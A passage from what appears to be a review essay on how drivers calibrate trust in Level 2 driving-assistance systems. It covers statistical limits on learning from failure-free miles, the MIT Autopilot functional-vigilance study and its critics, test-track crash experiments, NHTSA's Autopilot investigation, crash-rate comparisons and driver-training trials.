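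Whether rising trust is justified also depends on what competes for the driver's attention. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A pilot who leaves a reliable autopilot alone to deal with a fuel problem is still doing his job, but a driver reading a message is not. On a straight road, a driver can reasonably spend less effort on checking the lane position and more on watching the traffic ahead. The Utah commuters may have done something similar when they learned to supervise with less effort on the straight highway but not on the mountain one. Unlike texting, such a change is compatible with the constant supervision that Level 2 requires.

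### What 800 uneventful miles can show

Suppose a driver covers 800 miles in four weeks with the system on and sees no dangerous failure. The statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than three divided by the number of miles, which is 3/800, or about one failure per 267 miles.

The three comes from a short calculation. If failures occur at a constant average rate of r per mile, the probability of driving m miles without one is e⁻ʳᵐ. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

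e⁻ʳᵐ = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / m = 2.996 / m ≈ 3 / m.

A month without failures can't rule out a rate as high as one every 267 miles, but it doesn't show that the car fails that often. The table shows how likely such a month is for cars with different failure rates, and how many failures each would have in a year of driving at the same pace (10,400 miles).

| Average distance between dangerous failures | Chance of 800 miles without one | Failures expected in a year |
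|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 0.03% | 104 |
| 267 miles | 5% | 39 |
| 2,000 miles | 67% | 5 |
| 10,000 miles | 92% | 1 |
| 100,000 miles | 99% | 0.1 |

A month without a failure is strong evidence that the system does not fail every 100 miles, but it barely helps distinguish a system that fails every 2,000 miles from one that fails every 10,000. A driver who initially thought those two equally likely should be only 58% sure of having the more reliable one after that month. Weeks of driving without a failure can therefore justify believing that failures are uncommon, but not that they are too rare to watch for.

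Human drivers set a high standard for safety. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, cite Swedish figures of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 126 million kilometres of motorway driving. To show with the same confidence that a system's failures were that rare, a car would have to cover 378 million kilometres without a failure, which would take the driver in the example more than 22,000 years. The comparison is rough, since many uncorrected failures would injure nobody, but no one can learn from personal experience that a car is safe to leave unsupervised.

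Even the limit of one failure per 267 miles depends on several assumptions. The calculation treats failures as independent and equally likely on every mile. But a commuter may cover 800 miles by driving the same 20 miles of road 40 times, which teaches him a lot about that road and little about any other. He also has to recognise every failure. If the car drifts while he is reading and then corrects itself, he misses the failure, and if he brakes early, he never learns whether the car would have braked. The software also has to stay the same, but the cars in the Model 3 trial ran twelve versions during the study.

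The most doubtful assumption is that future conditions will resemble past ones. If only 20 of the 800 miles were in heavy rain, the limit for rain is 3/20, or one failure about every seven miles. If none were in fog, the driver has no evidence about fog. Drivers who sensibly switch the system off in bad conditions learn the least about how it performs in them, so their trust should not carry over the first time they leave it on in a snowstorm.

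### The argument from functional vigilance

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT took a more reassuring view in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They argued that Autopilot users maintain "functional vigilance", meaning that they notice critical signals and choose when and where to supervise the car instead of driving it. A driver who glances at the scenery on an empty road but takes over before roadworks could be functionally vigilant, even though a camera would record the glance as eyes off the road.

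Drivers in the study used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations" that might have led to a crash. They then judged whether the driver had anticipated each situation or responded in time. Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary posted on the technology site Slashdot, gives a slightly lower total of 8,682, over 323,384 miles of driving with and without Autopilot. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of cases and responded promptly in another 4.5%. None responded late or missed the problem, and the researchers classified the remaining 4.9% as "other".

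By the rule of three, no misses in 8,682 situations would put the true miss rate below about one in 2,900, if the situations were independent and none of the "other" cases was a miss. The drivers covered about 112,500 miles with Autopilot on and met a tricky situation roughly every 13 miles. At that rate, someone driving 800 miles a month with Autopilot on would miss, on average, at most one situation about every four years.

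The Utah commuters' behaviour partly supports the claim that drivers choose easier conditions for automation. They used it less when driving was difficult, but even then they used it most of the time.

The larger problem is that Fridman and colleagues looked for tricky situations only among moments when Autopilot disengaged. If a driver missed a hazard, left the system on and came to no harm, the sample would not include it. Drivers who took over were likely to have noticed something. The data therefore show that when drivers took over, they usually did so in good time, but not that they noticed nearly all hazards.

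The data contained no crashes either, but 112,500 miles without a crash rule out only crash rates above one per 37,500 miles. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer writes that many of the owners came from Tesla forums and may have wanted Autopilot to look safe. MIT screened the people who borrowed its cars and gave them more training than ordinary buyers get. Niedermeyer acknowledges that his poor relations with Fridman affected his view of the work, but the objections do not depend on his motives. Fridman and colleagues themselves warned that the drivers were unusually keen on technology and that problems might appear over longer periods.

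They also suggested that Autopilot's imperfections may have helped drivers stay vigilant. If so, better software could weaken the effect. Suppose an update made tricky situations a hundred times rarer, so that drivers met one every 1,300 miles on average. A driver covering 800 miles a month would then have a 54% chance of meeting none in a given month, and would get far less practice at spotting them. Researchers call this an irony of automation, because people pay less attention to a system as it improves and become worse at taking over when it fails.

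Later research on MIT's driving data looked at glances instead of takeovers. According to InsideEVs, a motoring site, researchers analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off. Drivers looked away from the road more with it on, and made fewer glances related to driving. The takeover and glance results could both be true of the same drivers, since someone who looks away more may still respond in time to every hazard he meets. But the glance results rule out the claim that Autopilot users watch the road as closely as when driving by hand.

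### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Functional vigilance depends on the assumption that a driver who is watching will act when necessary. Victor and colleagues tested this on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees who had not worked on driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a 2016 Volvo XC90 with special software that steered and kept its distance from the car ahead almost perfectly. They travelled at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic.

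After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing a balloon car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane. Participants could glimpse the obstacle in a curve 14 seconds before reaching it. When the car in front swerved, they were about three seconds, or 58 metres, away. An alert driver who reacts within a second and brakes hard can stop from 70 km/h in about 43 metres, so most participants should have been able to avoid the obstacle.

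The XC90 braked for the obstacle by itself only in the first of three experiments. In the other two, the researchers tried to prepare the participants for their role. Some received detailed written instructions, and others attended a class about a week earlier, with videos of good supervision and examples of situations the car could not handle. The car also reminded inattentive drivers to look at the road and, in some conditions, to hold the wheel.

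Victor and colleagues report that the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%; 95% confidence interval about 19% to 39%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers conclude that these drivers expected the car to deal with the obstacle and did not realise in time that they had to act.

Half an hour at 70 km/h covers at most 35 kilometres. By the rule of three, driving that far without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of one every 12 kilometres, yet it was apparently enough to make some people wait for the car to act. The setting may have encouraged them, since the researchers had described the study as being about "autonomous driving", a safety driver rode along, and Volvo's employees may think well of its cars. Some people might also choose to drive over a rubbish bag. The 28% does show that a driver can satisfy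 a gaze monitor and a steering sensor and still fail to supervise, but for these reasons it is not an estimate for ordinary roads.

Simulator studies also find slower responses under automation. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers first acted later with a hands-free system than in manual driving, leaving less time before a possible collision. When driving manually, most acted before the hazard had fully developed. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) examined steering failures that came without warning. Drivers' responses depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally busy they were, and the model built from these results predicts many unsafe outcomes in plausible situations.

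Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, tested 30 young men on a desktop simulator in manual, Level 2 and Level 4 modes. When participants braked, they braked about 1.05 seconds later in Level 2 mode than in manual mode. At 110 km/h, a car travels 32 metres in that time. But participants lost points for braking unnecessarily in Level 2 mode, which gave them a reason to hesitate, and they checked the car's status on a separate tablet.

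Drivers' trust ratings are a poor guide to whether they will brake in time. In a study of 30 people by Tang and colleagues, answers to a trust questionnaire beforehand did not reliably predict how participants' monitoring, hazard detection or reaction times differed between Level 2 and Level 4. A sample that small could have missed a moderate relationship.

Some owners also hold beliefs that would make a late response more likely. In the IIHS survey of regular users, about half of those with Super Cruise and many of those with Autopilot were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. If that comfort reflects what they believe the car can do, it is overtrust, even if they watch the road closely. The survey didn't test how these drivers respond in emergencies, so it can't show how many would respond too late.

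In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation of Autopilot in Teslas up to the 2023 model year, after reviewing 956 crashes in which the system was reportedly in use. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the collision, and in 19 of these for ten seconds or more. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that drivers expected more of the system than it could do.

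This review has the opposite bias from the MIT data because NHTSA examined crashes, while Fridman and colleagues mostly observed drivers who took over. Neither dataset can show how often drivers fail to respond, but the NHTSA cases show that it happens on public roads, with hazards that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that investigations of other Level 2 crashes also named overreliance as a contributing factor.

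Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have grown complacent, in remarks quoted by The Drive. But experienced users also do most of the driving, so they would have most of the accidents even if they were no more careless than beginners. Accidents may also have causes other than the driver's attitude. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that long periods of supervision themselves make people less able to take back control, which supports Moray and Inagaki's complaint that blaming the operator can hide a design fault.

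### Whether Level 2 systems change crash rates

Level 2 systems could prevent more crashes than they cause even if some drivers trust them too much, but crash data have not shown that they do. In July 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence of a benefit from partial automation in studies of BMW and Nissan models from the 2010s. The lack of a clear benefit does not show that the systems are harmful. They may have little effect on crashes, or they may prevent some while contributing to others.

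Features that step in when the driver makes a mistake have a better safety record than Level 2 systems. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a US government analysis in which cars with a lane-keeping aid were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road-departure crash than similar cars without one. Many cars have both this kind of aid and a Level 2 system, so researchers who compare new cars with old ones could credit the Level 2 system with preventing crashes that the lane-keeping aid or automatic emergency braking actually prevented.

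Comparisons per mile can also mislead because drivers use Level 2 systems mostly on motorways. In the Swedish figures cited by Victor and colleagues, drivers travelled 39.1 million kilometres per severe or fatal crash on all roads, but 126 million on motorways. Comparing automated driving on motorways with manual driving on all roads would therefore show a threefold advantage even if the system did nothing for safety. A fair comparison has to match the roads, the cars' ages and safety equipment, and preferably the drivers.

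NHTSA's crash reports can't be used to calculate crash rates, because they don't include how many miles people drove with each system on. Findings from older cars may not apply to current ones, because hands-free driving may encourage people to look away, while better driver monitoring may discourage it. To find out whether trust built up over months raises the risk of a crash, researchers would also need to compare crash rates in drivers' first weeks with those later on.

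### Whether training improves calibration

Driver training matters more as the technology reaches people who didn't seek it out. In *What Do We Tell Drivers*, Casner (2019) expected driver assistance to begin moving that year from optional equipment in expensive cars to standard equipment in cheaper ones. Dealers have little time to explain it. A 2015 J.D. Power report, cited by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, put the average new-car handover at about 30 minutes.

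Zhang, Guo and colleagues compared three ways of teaching 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used ACC or lane-keeping assistance. They randomly assigned twelve people to each method:

- reading extracts from owners' manuals
- studying summaries and pictures on a tablet, with more emphasis on the systems' limits
- driving through eight difficult situations in a simulator, such as a motorcycle ahead, a stationary car, fog and a closed lane

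Participants took a quiz before the training, right after it, and after a road drive within a week. The table gives the scores that the researchers' statistical models predict for middle-aged women, the models' reference group.

| Training and type of question | Before | Right after | After the road drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals, true/false | 64% | 92% | 89% |
| Tablet, true/false | 68% | 86% | 89% |
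| Simulator, true/false | 64% | 75% | 81% |
| Manuals, multiple choice | 17% | 66% | 63% |
| Tablet, multiple choice | 16% | 83% | 76% |
| Simulator, multiple choice | 24% | 64% | 66% |

All three groups knew much more after training and kept most of it for the week. According to the abstract, the tablet produced the greatest improvement, but its advantage over the manuals was significant only for multiple-choice questions right after training (p = .048) and was no longer significant by the time of the road drive (p = .128). The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same kind of quiz again.

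On the road, drivers who had trained on the tablet activated lane keeping 1.40 times as often as those who had read the manuals, and ACC 1.45 times as often. The researchers call this safer engagement, but these drivers may also have switched the systems off more often and had to restart them, or liked them more. The trial did not measure where drivers looked, and it can't show how they would behave months later, without an experimenter in the car.

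Earlier trials give reasons for caution about training. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of manuals and multimedia in which training slightly improved drivers' knowledge but barely changed their behaviour. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, even a class on the car's limits did not prevent the crashes. Drivers seem to learn facts about the system from training more easily than they learn to act on those facts in the seconds before a collision.

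### Descriptions, advertising and first-hand experience

The emphasis of a description can matter as much as its accuracy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Singer and others in which accurate training that stressed a system's abilities rather than its limits made people overconfident. This fits the Chemnitz simulator experiment, in which drivers given an idealised description recognised risky situations only after the system had failed in them.

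In an experiment published by the AAA Foundation in 2020, some people learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" through a description that stressed its abilities. Others learned about the same system under the name "DriveAssist", through a description that said more about its limits and the driver's duties. The first group expected more of the system and was more willing to do other things while using it. Because the name and the description changed together, the experiment can't show the effect of the name alone. But advertisements also combine a name with claims about the system, so the result is relevant to how people learn about these systems in practice.

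Reading the manual doesn't always correct a misleading first impression. Zhang, Guo and colleagues reviewed manuals from 12 car makers and found different names for similar functions, different speed ranges, and limited guidance on when the systems would not work. A driver who changes cars may therefore bring trust that suited the old car but not the new one. Common terms would help, but car makers would still have to state in each manual what that car cannot do.

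Drivers can also learn a system's limits by encountering them, as Walker and colleagues' participants did in curves with an expert beside them. Ordinary drivers can't safely encounter every hazard this way, and the ACC drivers in Chemnitz gradually forgot the limits they had never encountered.

A simulator can safely show people rare failures, although in the Michigan trial it taught facts no better than the manuals did. If simulator training has an advantage, it should appear in how drivers respond to a real hazard, which a quiz can't measure. Researchers could test this by training some new owners in a simulator and others with a manual, filming both groups for several months, then testing them on a track where the car ahead swerves around an obstacle.
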